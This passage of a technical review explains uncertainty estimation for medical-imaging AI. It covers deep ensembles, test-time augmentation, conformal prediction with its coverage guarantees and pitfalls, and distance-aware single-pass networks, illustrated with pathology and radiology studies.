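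Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble is a Bayesian method. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented it as non-Bayesian because Bayesian averaging assumes that one set of weights is correct and averages the candidates according to their plausibility, whereas an ensemble combines models that may all be wrong. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that an ensemble can approximate the Bayesian average better than some explicitly Bayesian methods, because it includes solutions from several low-loss regions. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats the ensemble as a rough posterior concentrated around a few solutions. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues derived ensembles and variational Bayesian methods from one mathematical theory in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (2023).

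*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) argues that the average of an ensemble's predictions is exactly Bayesian. The argument assumes that every network fits the training data as well as its design allows. If all the networks fit equally well, Bayes' rule keeps equal prior weights equal, so the plain average is the Bayesian one. But this prior puts all its weight on networks found by training on the same data. The theorem also applies to a single network that fits this well, so it cannot by itself explain why five networks would give better uncertainty estimates than one. It also doesn't guarantee that the networks will disagree when they are wrong.

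*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) describes ensembles as widely reported to be among the strongest uncertainty estimators, though each network needs its own full training run. Ensembles are also slower to run, since every image must pass through every network. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a five-network ensemble took roughly four times as long per image as a dropout model.

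### Errors that the networks share

Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that the networks make different ones. Suppose each network's error averages zero over many cases and has variance s², and the errors of any two networks have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors contains M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average error:

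[M s² + M(M − 1) r s²] / M² = s² [r + (1 − r)/M]

The table shows how much of the original error variance remains.

| Correlation between errors | 1 network | 5 networks | 20 networks | Unlimited networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

At a correlation of 0.8, adding 15 networks to the first five barely reduces the error. The formula also shows how much error the uncertainty score misses. The expected variance between the networks' answers equals the squared error that averaging removes, s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/M). With five networks and a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.16 s², so the other 84% of the squared error does not appear as disagreement.

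High correlations are plausible because the networks share a design, training images and any mistakes in the labels. If most malignant nodules in the training set carry a radiologist's measuring marks, all five networks can learn to rely on them. They may then all classify an unmarked cancer as benign, as the four models did for patient C in the earlier example.

Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement between networks helps detect unfamiliar data beyond what each network's own uncertainty shows. Their ensembles disagreed more on photographs from a new source than on familiar ones, but among photographs on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for both sources. The rise in disagreement therefore came with a rise in the networks' own uncertainty, which can be measured without an ensemble. They also compared an ensemble of four networks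 with one larger network of similar accuracy, and both improved on the original small network in largely the same cases. A developer who has enough computing power for an ensemble could therefore consider a single larger network instead, although these results come from everyday photographs and may not hold for small medical datasets.

### Altered copies of one image

Test-time augmentation is a cheaper method that needs only one trained network. The software makes altered copies of the patient's image, for example by rotating it, enlarging it or adding noise. It runs each copy through the network, averages the outputs and uses their spread as the uncertainty score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, gave the procedure a mathematical basis by treating the scan as one of many possible images of the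 same patient:

X = T(X₀) + e

Here X₀ is an underlying image in some standard position, T is a change of position, orientation or size, and e is noise. The software draws T and e at random, reverses them to get a possible X₀, and runs the network on that. If the task is to outline a tumour, the software then applies T to the outline to line it up with the original scan. A diagnosis doesn't need this step because it doesn't depend on how the image is turned.

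Wang and colleagues call the spread in predictions across augmented copies of an image aleatoric uncertainty, because the image varies while the weights stay fixed. This is only partly right, because a diagnosis that changes when a tile is rotated by 90 degrees is a network error that training on rotated tiles could correct. Augmentation also cannot show whether other, equally plausible weights would give a different answer. A lung-cancer model may give the same wrong diagnosis for every rotated copy of a kidney tumour.

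Unlike dropout and ensembles, augmentation works on commercial products whose weights the hospital cannot see. Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, simulated this situation with CT models for two emergencies, blood clots in the lungs and bleeding inside the skull. They made 18 altered copies of each scan and used about 2,000 labelled scans per task to learn how much each copy should count. The table shows the expected calibration errors.

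| Method | Lung clots | Bleeding in the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.239 | 0.051 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.032 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.240 | 0.050 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.224 | 0.031 |
| Augmentation, plain average | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| Augmentation, learned weights | 0.109 | 0.029 |

The comparison puts the ensemble at a disadvantage because its three networks all began from the same pretrained weights, which probably made them more alike, and because the researchers did not adjust its output using the labelled scans. For bleeding, the differences between the three best methods are smaller than the variation between training runs. Better calibration did not make the models better at finding disease. The clot model's AUROC for detecting clots was only about 0.65, and augmentation did not improve it.

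Augmentation can sharply reduce accuracy if the network has never seen altered images. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested 12 combinations of network and dataset, averaging predictions over 50 altered copies of each image. Accuracy fell in 11 of them. On tiles of colorectal tissue, one network's accuracy dropped from 87.0% to 55.4%. The networks had trained only on unaltered images, and the images were 28 pixels wide, so even a slight rotation changed many of the pixels. Accuracy would probably fall less with larger images, but a developer should still check it before using the spread of the predictions.

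### Lymph-node tiles from another country

Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, compared dropout, an ensemble and augmentation on the same task, which was to detect breast-cancer metastases in lymph-node tiles. They trained five networks on slides from two Dutch centres, using the same kinds of image alteration in training as in testing. They tested the networks on other Dutch slides and on slides from a Swedish centre. The ensemble made five predictions per tile, while dropout and augmentation each made 50.

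The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors. The "average" uncertainty score depends only on how close the average probability is to 0.5, and the "disagreement" score is the entropy gap. The single network's score is how close its probability is to 0.5.

| Method and score | Dutch slides | Swedish slides |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Dropout, average | 0.626 | 0.622 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 0.626 | 0.592 |
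| Augmentation, average | 0.807 | 0.788 |
| Augmentation, disagreement | 0.816 | 0.768 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.818 | 0.791 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 0.828 | 0.769 |

On the Dutch slides, disagreement within the ensemble was the best uncertainty score. On the Swedish slides it did worse than a single network's softmax output, so it lost its advantage under the domain shift it was meant to detect. The ensemble's average score beat the single network on both sets of slides, but only by 0.01 to 0.02, and it required five times the training. Researchers have also compared disagreement with the average score on prostate MRI, but that work belongs with the evidence on referral.

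Dropout's poor result may be due more to this setup than to the method. The average of 50 passes should be close to the network's ordinary output, yet it ranked errors far worse. The researchers put a single dropout layer just before the output and switched off half its units, whereas Dolezal and colleagues got useful results with a rate of 10%. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues argue, however, that a different rate would be unlikely to make dropout outperform the other methods.

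Some reports of ensembles beating dropout are less credible. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Laksara and Thayasivam, 2025) reports an expected calibration error of 0.07 for an ensemble of nine chest X-ray networks and 0.76 for dropout. An error of 0.76 would imply an average cross-entropy above 1.1, but the paper reports 0.25 for dropout, so the two dropout figures can hardly both be right. The nine networks also differed in design and loss function, so the improvement cannot be attributed to random initialization.

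All the methods in the lymph-node study did worse on lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that is harder to see under the microscope. The networks classified 82% of tiles correctly in a test set with lobular tumours, against 94% in one with the more common ductal type. The ensemble's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.68 on the lobular set and 0.84 on the ductal set, so it was worse at flagging errors on the set where it made more of them. The lobular tiles came from only 14 slides with tumour. The paper's abstract describes the methods as "detecting between 70 and 90%" of the errors, but this appears to restate the AUROCs, which do not measure the share of errors detected.

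### Cross-validation folds are not a deep ensemble

Many medical researchers build ensembles from the five networks they already trained for cross-validation. nnU-Net, a standard program for outlining organs and tumours, splits the training data into five parts, or folds, and trains five networks, each on all but one fold. In *Lost in the Folds* (2026), Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues checked 14 studies that used ensembles to estimate uncertainty in outlines. Ten had used cross-validation folds, and seven of those called the result a deep ensemble.

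Suppose that in five-fold cross-validation, all the examples of a rare tumour fall into one fold. Four networks train on them and one does not, and the networks may disagree about the next such tumour for that reason alone. In a deep ensemble, all five networks would have trained on those examples, so any disagreement would have another cause.

Kirscher and colleagues compared five fold networks with five networks of the same design and settings, trained on all the cases from different random starts. They used pelvic MRI, abdominal CT and retinal photographs, each outlined by at least three people. The table shows results on familiar data. The Dice score measures overlap with the agreed outline, from 0 to 1. The area under the error curve measures how well disagreement identifies poor outlines for referral, and lower is better.

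| Measure | Ensemble | Pelvic MRI | Abdominal CT | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score | Folds | 0.846 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.852 | 0.936 | 0.932 |
| Average calibration error | Folds | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.199 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
| Area under the error curve | Folds | 0.097 | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.055 |

The deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. Their advantage for referral was tiny and not significant on any dataset, so the paper's recommendation to prefer them for detecting failures has weak support. Neither type was consistently better under domain shift. On the CT scans and retinal photographs, uncertainty from the folds was slightly better at matching the places where experts disagreed.

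Each fold network trained on 80% of the cases and each deep-ensemble network on all of them, so some of the improvement in calibration may come from the extra data. Training five networks from different random starts on the same 80% would have separated the effect of the extra data from that of the ensemble method. If a hospital already has fold networks and needs reliable probabilities, the results support recalibrating them or training a deep ensemble, but they give little reason to expect better referrals.

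### When the scan itself lacks information

Ensembles do worse when the main source of uncertainty is missing measurements. An MRI scanner records frequency measurements, from which software calculates an image. A faster scan records fewer of them, so the software has to fill in the rest. *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (Eldaly, Figini and Alexander, 2026) does this with an explicit Bayesian model that combines the physics of the scanner with a prior assumption about images, for example that brightness changes sharply only at a few edges. The software draws thousands of images that are plausible under both and uses their standard deviation at each pixel as the uncertainty score.

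The researchers compared Bayesian models with ensembles of two kinds of reconstruction network on brain scans, keeping between 5% and 40% of the measurements. The correlation between each method's uncertainty map and its actual errors was 0.70 to 0.75 for the Bayesian models and 0.20 to 0.40 for the ensembles.

A likely reason is that every network in an ensemble receives the same incomplete measurements and has learned to fill the gaps from the same images, so the networks can agree on a detail that the measurements don't support. Eldaly and colleagues also used only the spread between the networks' images, without the predicted variances that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues included for numerical outputs. Those variances are meant to capture uncertainty from incomplete measurements, so an ensemble that included them might have done better.

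The Bayesian model took 7 to 9.5 minutes per image on a laptop. The comparison also used a random pattern of measurements that real scanners do not use, and its images were of healthy volunteers. A tumour may violate the model's assumptions about what an image looks like, and the study does not show whether the model's uncertainty would rise if it did.

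## Conformal prediction: sets of answers with a chosen error rate

Dropout and ensembles give each case an uncertainty score, but a hospital cannot tell from the score alone how many errors to expect below a given threshold. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to turn any model's scores into prediction sets, which list the answers the procedure cannot rule out. The developer chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and the sets will contain the true answer for at least 90% of new cases on average if those cases resemble the labelled ones. The share of cases whose set contains the true answer is called the coverage.

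The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it works with many kinds of systems. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* builds it into a lung-cancer system called TRUECAM, and *Impact of uncertainty quantification through conformal prediction on volume assessment* applies it to prostate volumes on MRI. Other researchers use it with language models.

### Setting the cut-off

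Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. The most common version today is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out in four steps:

1. Hold back n labelled cases that the model did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
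2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its true label. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the cut-off, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉. Here a is the chosen error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, calculate 1 minus the probability of each possible label, and keep every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

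With 99 calibration biopsies and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th score is 0.80, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.20. With a more accurate model, the 90th score might be 0.30, and the software would then keep only labels with a probability of at least 0.70. The table shows the sets for three new biopsies under each cut-off.

| Probability of cancer / benign | Set at a cut-off of 0.80 | Set at a cut-off of 0.30 |
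|---|---|---|
| 0.93 / 0.07 | Cancer | Cancer |
| 0.62 / 0.38 | Cancer, benign | Empty |
| 0.10 / 0.90 | Benign | Benign |

Either way, the first and third biopsies get a single answer. The second goes to a pathologist, because neither a set with both labels nor an empty set picks one label. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, which predicts whether lung cancers will respond to treatment, advises clinicians to take a two-label set as a sign that the measurements are not enough to tell. Such a patient may need closer monitoring or another test, but the set is not a reason to change treatment.

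Researchers often interpret an empty set as a sign of novelty, meaning that the case is unlike the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) does this, and treats a two-label set as a sign of ambiguity. Whether these interpretations hold depends on the score. In the table, the same middling biopsy gets two labels at one cut-off and none at the other. A kidney tumour that a lung-cancer model classifies with a probability of 0.95 would get a single label at both. An empty set is better evidence of novelty when the score measures distance from known cases, as in one of the paper's tests. A case far from every example of both classes would then have a high score for both.

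The choice of score also matters when there are many possible answers. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the score in step 2 gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. An alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. If a model gives a skin lesion a 0.5 probability of being a mole and a 0.3 probability of being a melanoma, and it is a melanoma, the score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The remaining steps are the same.

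### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee follows from a short argument about ranks. Suppose the new biopsy and the 99 calibration biopsies come from the same source in random order. The score of the new biopsy's true label is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the set contains the true label. In general, if no scores are tied,

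1 − a ≤ P(set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − a + 1/(n + 1)

The coverage guarantee holds regardless of the model's accuracy or calibration. If the scores were random noise, the sets would still reach 90% coverage, but they would include too many labels to be useful. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. A new scanner or a change in the share of patients who have cancer breaks this assumption.

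Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates give the formula for how much coverage varies from one set to another. With 1,000 calibration cases, long-run coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. With the example's 99 cases, the same formula gives a range of roughly 83% to 95%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that actual coverage can fall below the stated level, especially when the procedure uses limited data poorly.

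The 90% is also an average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. If the sets always contain the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, coverage is exactly 90%. No procedure can guarantee 90% coverage for each patient without further assumptions about the data.

The under-covered group can be the patients for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested adaptive prediction sets on images of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but it was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common class, and below it for every other class, including melanoma.

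In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in lung cancer. They took a model that uses clinical data to predict death within two years and applied it to 123 patients from another collection, 28 of whom had died. They adjusted the model's probabilities to the local death rate and set the cut-off for 90% coverage. A patient whose set contained only "survival" needed no human review. Across 200 random splits of the patients, coverage averaged 91% overall but only 61% among those who died, and the system released the other 39% without review.

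This result is compatible with the guarantee. If a share π of patients die and every miss occurs among them, coverage for those patients can be as low as 1 − a/π, which is 56% for π = 0.228 and a = 0.1. For a condition that affects fewer than 10% of patients, as cancer does in screening, the sets could miss every case and still meet a 90% guarantee.

### A separate cut-off for each class

A partial remedy is class-wise calibration, or Mondrian conformal prediction. The developer sets one cut-off from the cancer calibration cases and another from the benign ones. The true class of a new case is unknown, so the software tests both labels, checking "cancer" against the cancer cut-off and "benign" against the benign one. Each class then has its own coverage guarantee.

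Suppose the cancer cut-off is 0.90 and the benign cut-off is 0.40. The software keeps "cancer" if its probability is at least 0.10 and "benign" if its probability is at least 0.60. A biopsy with a 0.15 probability of cancer would have been labelled only benign under the earlier shared cut-off of 0.80, but now it gets both labels and goes to a pathologist. Class-wise coverage also still holds if cancer becomes more or less common, as long as the mix of images within each class stays the same.

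Class-wise calibration needs more labelled cases. The rank k cannot exceed the number of calibration cases in a class, so each class needs at least 1/a − 1 cases, which is 9 for an error rate of 10% and 999 for an error rate of 0.1%. With fewer, the cut-off becomes infinite and every set includes that label. In Li and colleagues' study, the 31 calibration patients included about seven deaths on average. Class-wise calibration cut the share of dying patients released without review from 39% to 1.7%, mainly by raising the share of all patients sent to review from 42.5% to 96%.

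Developers can calibrate separately for age groups, skin colours or hospitals in the same way, but each combination needs its own calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that these cases are hard to collect for rare conditions, and that a developer who has them might do better to use them to train the classifier.

### Prostate biopsies in Stockholm

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022), the best-known test in cancer pathology, used class-wise calibration and biopsies from STHLM3, a screening trial of men aged 50 to 69. Of 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men, the researchers used 6,951 to train the model and the other 837, from 123 men, for calibration. An ensemble of 30 networks detected cancer in small patches of each slide, another 30 graded it, and a further model combined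 their outputs into a result for the whole biopsy. The researchers tested the system on 3,059 biopsies from 676 men, divided into six sets.

The table gives the results for three tasks, with one pathologist's diagnosis as the reference. A prediction set counts as an error if it contains at least one answer but not the true one. A biopsy counts as referred if its set is empty or contains several answers including the true one.

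| Task and target coverage | Biopsies | Errors when the model answers every case | Errors with prediction sets | Correct single answers | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cancer, 99.9% | 794 | 14 | 1 | 618 | 175 (22%) |
| Finding cancer in atypical tissue, 99.9% | 179 | 44 | 3 | 33 | 143 (80%) |
| Grading cancer, 67% | 354 | 117 | 98 | 174 | 82 (23%) |
| Grading cancer, 80% | 354 | 117 | 62 | 132 | 160 (45%) |

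On 794 ordinary biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the model alone missed 10 cancers and called 4 benign biopsies cancer. With prediction sets it missed one cancer, but pathologists would have to read 175 of the biopsies.

A 99.9% target needs at least 999 calibration cases per class, but Olsson and colleagues had only 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. Under the standard rule, every set would have held both labels. Their description suggests that they instead dropped a label when fewer than 0.1% of the calibration biopsies with that label had a more extreme score, which with so few biopsies means that none did. A new benign biopsy has a 1 in 472 chance of being more extreme than all 471, and a new biopsy with cancer has a 1 in 367 chance of being more extreme than all 366. The data therefore support error rates of about 0.2% for benign biopsies and 0.3% for cancers, and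 the one miss among 354 cancers is consistent with the 0.3% rate. Both rates assume that the biopsies are independent, although each man contributed about seven.

The atypical biopsies came from 108 benign conditions that can resemble cancer and 71 rare forms of cancer. Referral removed 41 of the 44 errors, but the system answered only 36 of the 179 cases and got 3 of those (8%) wrong. It gave both labels to 106 of the 108 benign biopsies and classified the other two, both normal glands, as cancer, so it cleared none of them. The model without prediction sets had diagnosed 74 of the 108 correctly. This is still a reasonable outcome for a laboratory, since pathologists also find such tissue difficult, but it saves them almost no work.

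Conformal prediction helped much less with grading. Pathologists grade prostate cancer from 1 to 5 and often disagree, so Olsson and colleagues set the target at 67%, the level of agreement an expert panel had defined as consensus. Errors fell from 117 to 98. If all 98 errors were single grades, only 64% of the system's single-grade answers were right, compared with 67% when the model graded every cancer. The same calculation gives 68% at the 80% target. The 64% and 68% would be somewhat higher if some errors were sets of several wrong grades. For grade 1, the most common, the error rate rose from 15% to 28% at the 67% target. Raising the target to 85% for that grade alone reduced total errors to 70, but Olsson and colleagues describe this change as a response to the first results and tested it on the same biopsies, which risks data leakage.

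The sets were more useful as a description of expert disagreement. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had each graded, the sets contained 65% of the individual votes at the 67% target and 83% at the 80% target. Sets with more than one grade usually had two, so a pathologist who sees "grade 2 or 3" learns roughly where colleagues would differ. Sets do not always match expert opinion this well. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels of several experts and found that coverage alone overestimated the sets' quality, because it does not account for the unlikely classes they also include.

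### The same referrals from a plain threshold

The comparison of 14 errors with 1 favours conformal prediction, because a set with both labels can never count as an error. A system that gave both labels to every biopsy would make no errors at all. The fairer measure is the error rate among single answers, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive for two classes. Two-label sets are never wrong and empty sets always are, so

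a = share of empty sets + (error rate among single answers × share of single answers)

error rate among single answers = (a − share of empty sets) / share of single answers

If a is 10%, no sets are empty, and half the cases get a single label, then 20% of those labels are wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues give an extreme example in which 90% of the sets hold both labels and the other 10% hold one wrong label. Coverage is 90%, as intended, but every single-label answer is wrong.

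In Olsson and colleagues' main test, just 1 of the 619 single answers was wrong. However, they compared the system with a model that answered all 794 biopsies, not with one that referred its 175 least confident answers. A plain confidence threshold could have done that without any conformal calculation.

With two classes and one shared cut-off, conformal prediction and a simple confidence threshold lead to identical decisions. At a cut-off of 0.80, a set holds a single label exactly when the model's confidence is above 0.80. Referring every case with a confidence of 0.80 or less therefore sends the same patients to the pathologist and produces the same errors. Class-wise calibration, which Olsson and colleagues used, amounts to setting two limits on the probability of cancer and referring any biopsy that falls between them. A developer could set the same limits by hand. *Selective Classification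 via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) notes that, for two classes, finding such sets is equivalent to selective classification, which means answering only some cases.

Errors therefore fell from 14 to 1 because biopsies were referred and because the model's probabilities ranked its mistakes well. Referring 175 biopsies at random would have left about 11 errors. Conformal prediction was used to choose the limits from calibration cases and a stated target error rate, without using the test set. Dolezal and colleagues' dropout thresholds for lung cancer also came from training data, but they had no target error rate.

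Mehrtens and colleagues go further and cite Olsson and colleagues' study as an incorrect use of conformal prediction. They argue that the guarantee applies to all the sets together and gives the developer no control over how many single answers there will be or how accurate they are. The formula above partly answers this objection, because a hospital that has run the system on many new cases can count the single answers and empty sets and estimate the error rate among single answers without knowing any diagnoses. For example, if a = 5% and 1,000 cases produce 700 single answers and no empty sets, about 50 of the 700 answers, or 7%, should be wrong. But the hospital learns this only after choosing a, and the estimate fails if the new cases differ from the calibration cases.

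Mehrtens and colleagues recommend that developers who want a low error rate among answered cases set that target directly. The developer looks for a confidence threshold above which accuracy is at least, say, 98%, and uses a statistical bound to keep the risk of choosing a threshold that misses the target below a set limit. This too needs plenty of data, because few calibration cases remain above a strict threshold. In lymph-node images, the researchers could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration tiles than with 1,000.

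Conformal prediction is more useful when there are many possible answers, because a short list can narrow a diagnosis without settling it. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most of the sets contained both kinds and were of little use for deciding on treatment. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a score designed to produce more single answers at the same coverage. More single answers mean fewer referrals, but just as many patients can still have the true answer missing from their set.

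### Failed coverage as an alarm

A new scanner breaks the guarantee, and Olsson and colleagues used this to detect when their model had become unreliable. They retrained the system on images from one make of scanner and tested it on 449 slides scanned on both that make and another. The sets were valid on images from the training make, but on images from the other make the error rate exceeded the chosen rate at every level. Since the slides were the same, the scanner must have caused the difference.

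They then examined how many cases a hospital would need to detect that its slides differed from the calibration slides. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the predictions on the two sets. From random samples of increasing size, they estimated that 49 cases were enough to detect the new scanner, 10 to detect slides from another Stockholm laboratory with a different scanner, and 12 to detect slides from Stavanger in Norway.

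The two smaller numbers may partly reflect a different mix of patients. In the calibration set, 56% of biopsies were benign, compared with 33% at the other Stockholm laboratory and 71% in Stavanger. A test that compares all the predictions together can detect such a difference even if the model classifies each slide as well as before. With thousands of cases, it can also detect differences too small to matter. Large gaps are more worrying. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of tabular data around the COVID-19 pandemic, the gap between old and new scores was 0.68 to 0.96, out of a maximum of 1, on the tasks where coverage collapsed.

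Measuring coverage is a more direct way to detect a failing model, but it requires the true diagnoses. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease on patients from another hospital database. Coverage fell from as high as 97% to between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of the new patients, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. Staff who monitored only the number of referrals would not have noticed the problem. In pathology, the true diagnoses may be available within days if pathologists read a sample of the slides themselves. For a model that predicts five-year survival, a drop in coverage could be detected years too late. Because coverage is measured across patients, a drop also does not identify which of the first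 49 patients received a wrong answer.

A hospital that knows of a shift can try to correct the calibration, for example by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients. If half the calibration scans are of infants and half of adults, but infants make up 5% of the hospital's patients, each infant's score gets a weight of 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 1.9. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that this restores the guarantee if the weights are known and the relation between image and diagnosis has stayed the same. A new stain or scanner can change that relation. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* assigned pancreatic cancers from a different group of patients to molecular subtypes. Coverage was 85% against a target of 95%, with or without such weights.

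Recalibrating on fresh labelled cases from the new hospital is more reliable. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumour in lymph-node tiles from three hospitals and applied them to tiles from two others, where coverage fell short of the target. Recalibrating on 1,000 of the new tiles restored it. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reported a similar result after recalibrating on 1,000 blood-cell images from an outside collection, with coverage of 90.2% for a 90% target and 94.6% for a 95% target. Recalibration doesn't change the model's predictions, so it can restore coverage only by changing the size of the sets. No set held more than one answer on the original blood-cell images, but 6.4% of sets did on the outside images at the 95% target. In both studies the calibration images came from the same collection as the test images, which makes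 exchangeability easier to satisfy than with future patients.

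## Single-pass methods: distance from the training data and learned evidence

Dropout and ensembles both need several passes per image, which makes them slow on whole-slide images. A slide with 1,000 tiles takes 1,000 passes for a plain diagnosis, but 30,000 with the 30 passes per tile that Dolezal and colleagues used. At 100 tiles per second, the time per slide would rise from 10 seconds to 5 minutes. When dropout acts only on the last layers, developers can avoid much of this extra computation by running the earlier layers once, because their output is the same in every pass. The networks in a deep ensemble share no layers, so each one must run in full on every tile.

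Single-pass methods get the prediction and the uncertainty score from the same run. Some measure how far a new image is from the training data. Evidential deep learning trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class.

### Distance from the training data

Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, a network modified to become less certain far from its training data. In a longer account, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), they derived the probabilities that limit the worst possible loss on unfamiliar images:

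p(y | x) = q × p_known(y | x) + (1 − q) × 1/K

Here q is the probability that the image is of a kind the model was trained on, p_known is the model's usual output, and K is the number of classes. If a two-class model gives cancer a probability of 0.95, the result is 0.905 when q is 0.9 and 0.545 when q is 0.1. The rule is cautious because it assumes that an unfamiliar case has the most damaging answer possible, such as a cancer that needs a completely different treatment. Using the rule requires an estimate of q.

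Ordinary networks estimate this badly because of feature collapse. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and training rewards only features that separate the known classes. A lung-cancer network may therefore give a kidney tumour almost the same features as a lung adenocarcinoma. To prevent this, the distance between two images' features, h(x₁) and h(x₂), should stay roughly in proportion to the distance between the images:

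L₁ × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ L₂ × d(x₁, x₂)

Spectral normalisation enforces the upper limit. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch the distance between two inputs. At each training step the software estimates this factor and, if it exceeds a chosen limit, scales the weights down to meet that limit. If the factor is 4 and the limit is 1, it divides the weights by 4.

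An upper limit alone cannot prevent collapse, since a layer that maps every image to the same point would satisfy it. The lower limit comes from the shortcuts in residual networks, which add each block's input to the output of its learned layers. Networks without shortcuts don't guarantee a lower limit. If the learned layers in a block multiply distances by at most 0.9, two inputs that are 1 apart stay at least 0.1 apart after the shortcut is added.

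The second modification replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, which bases its output on similarity to the training cases:

similarity = exp(−d² / 2)

where d is the distance between two tiles' features. The table shows a simplified case with one training tile, for which the layer has learned a logit of 3 for squamous cell carcinoma, while the logit for adenocarcinoma stays at 0. The variance is 1 minus the square of the similarity.

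| Distance from the training tile | Similarity | Average logit | Variance | Probability of squamous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.82 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

As the distance grows, the logit returns to 0 and the variance rises, so the probability approaches 0.5. (The last column averages the softmax over the possible logits, using a standard approximation.)

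An exact Gaussian process compares every pair of training tiles, which would require nearly 10¹² comparisons for 941 slides with 1,000 tiles each. Liu and colleagues' method approximates the similarities with a fixed set of random features, so the size of the calculation depends on the number of features instead. In the simplest case, with a single feature equal to 1 for every tile and a standard setting, the variance after n training tiles is 1/(n + 1). It falls from 0.1 after 9 tiles to 0.01 after 99, whereas the spread from fixed-rate dropout may not shrink at all.

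Gillis and Trappenberg rate the method among the strongest for a single network, close to a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar data, but note that it does not capture the differences between networks trained from separate starting points. The distance also depends on the features, so a new stain could move a familiar tumour far from the training data, while an unfamiliar tumour with a similar texture could remain close.

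### Evidence as an output

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a layer that outputs a number eₖ, zero or higher, for each of K classes. They call this number evidence and calculate

aₖ = eₖ + 1

S = Σₖ aₖ

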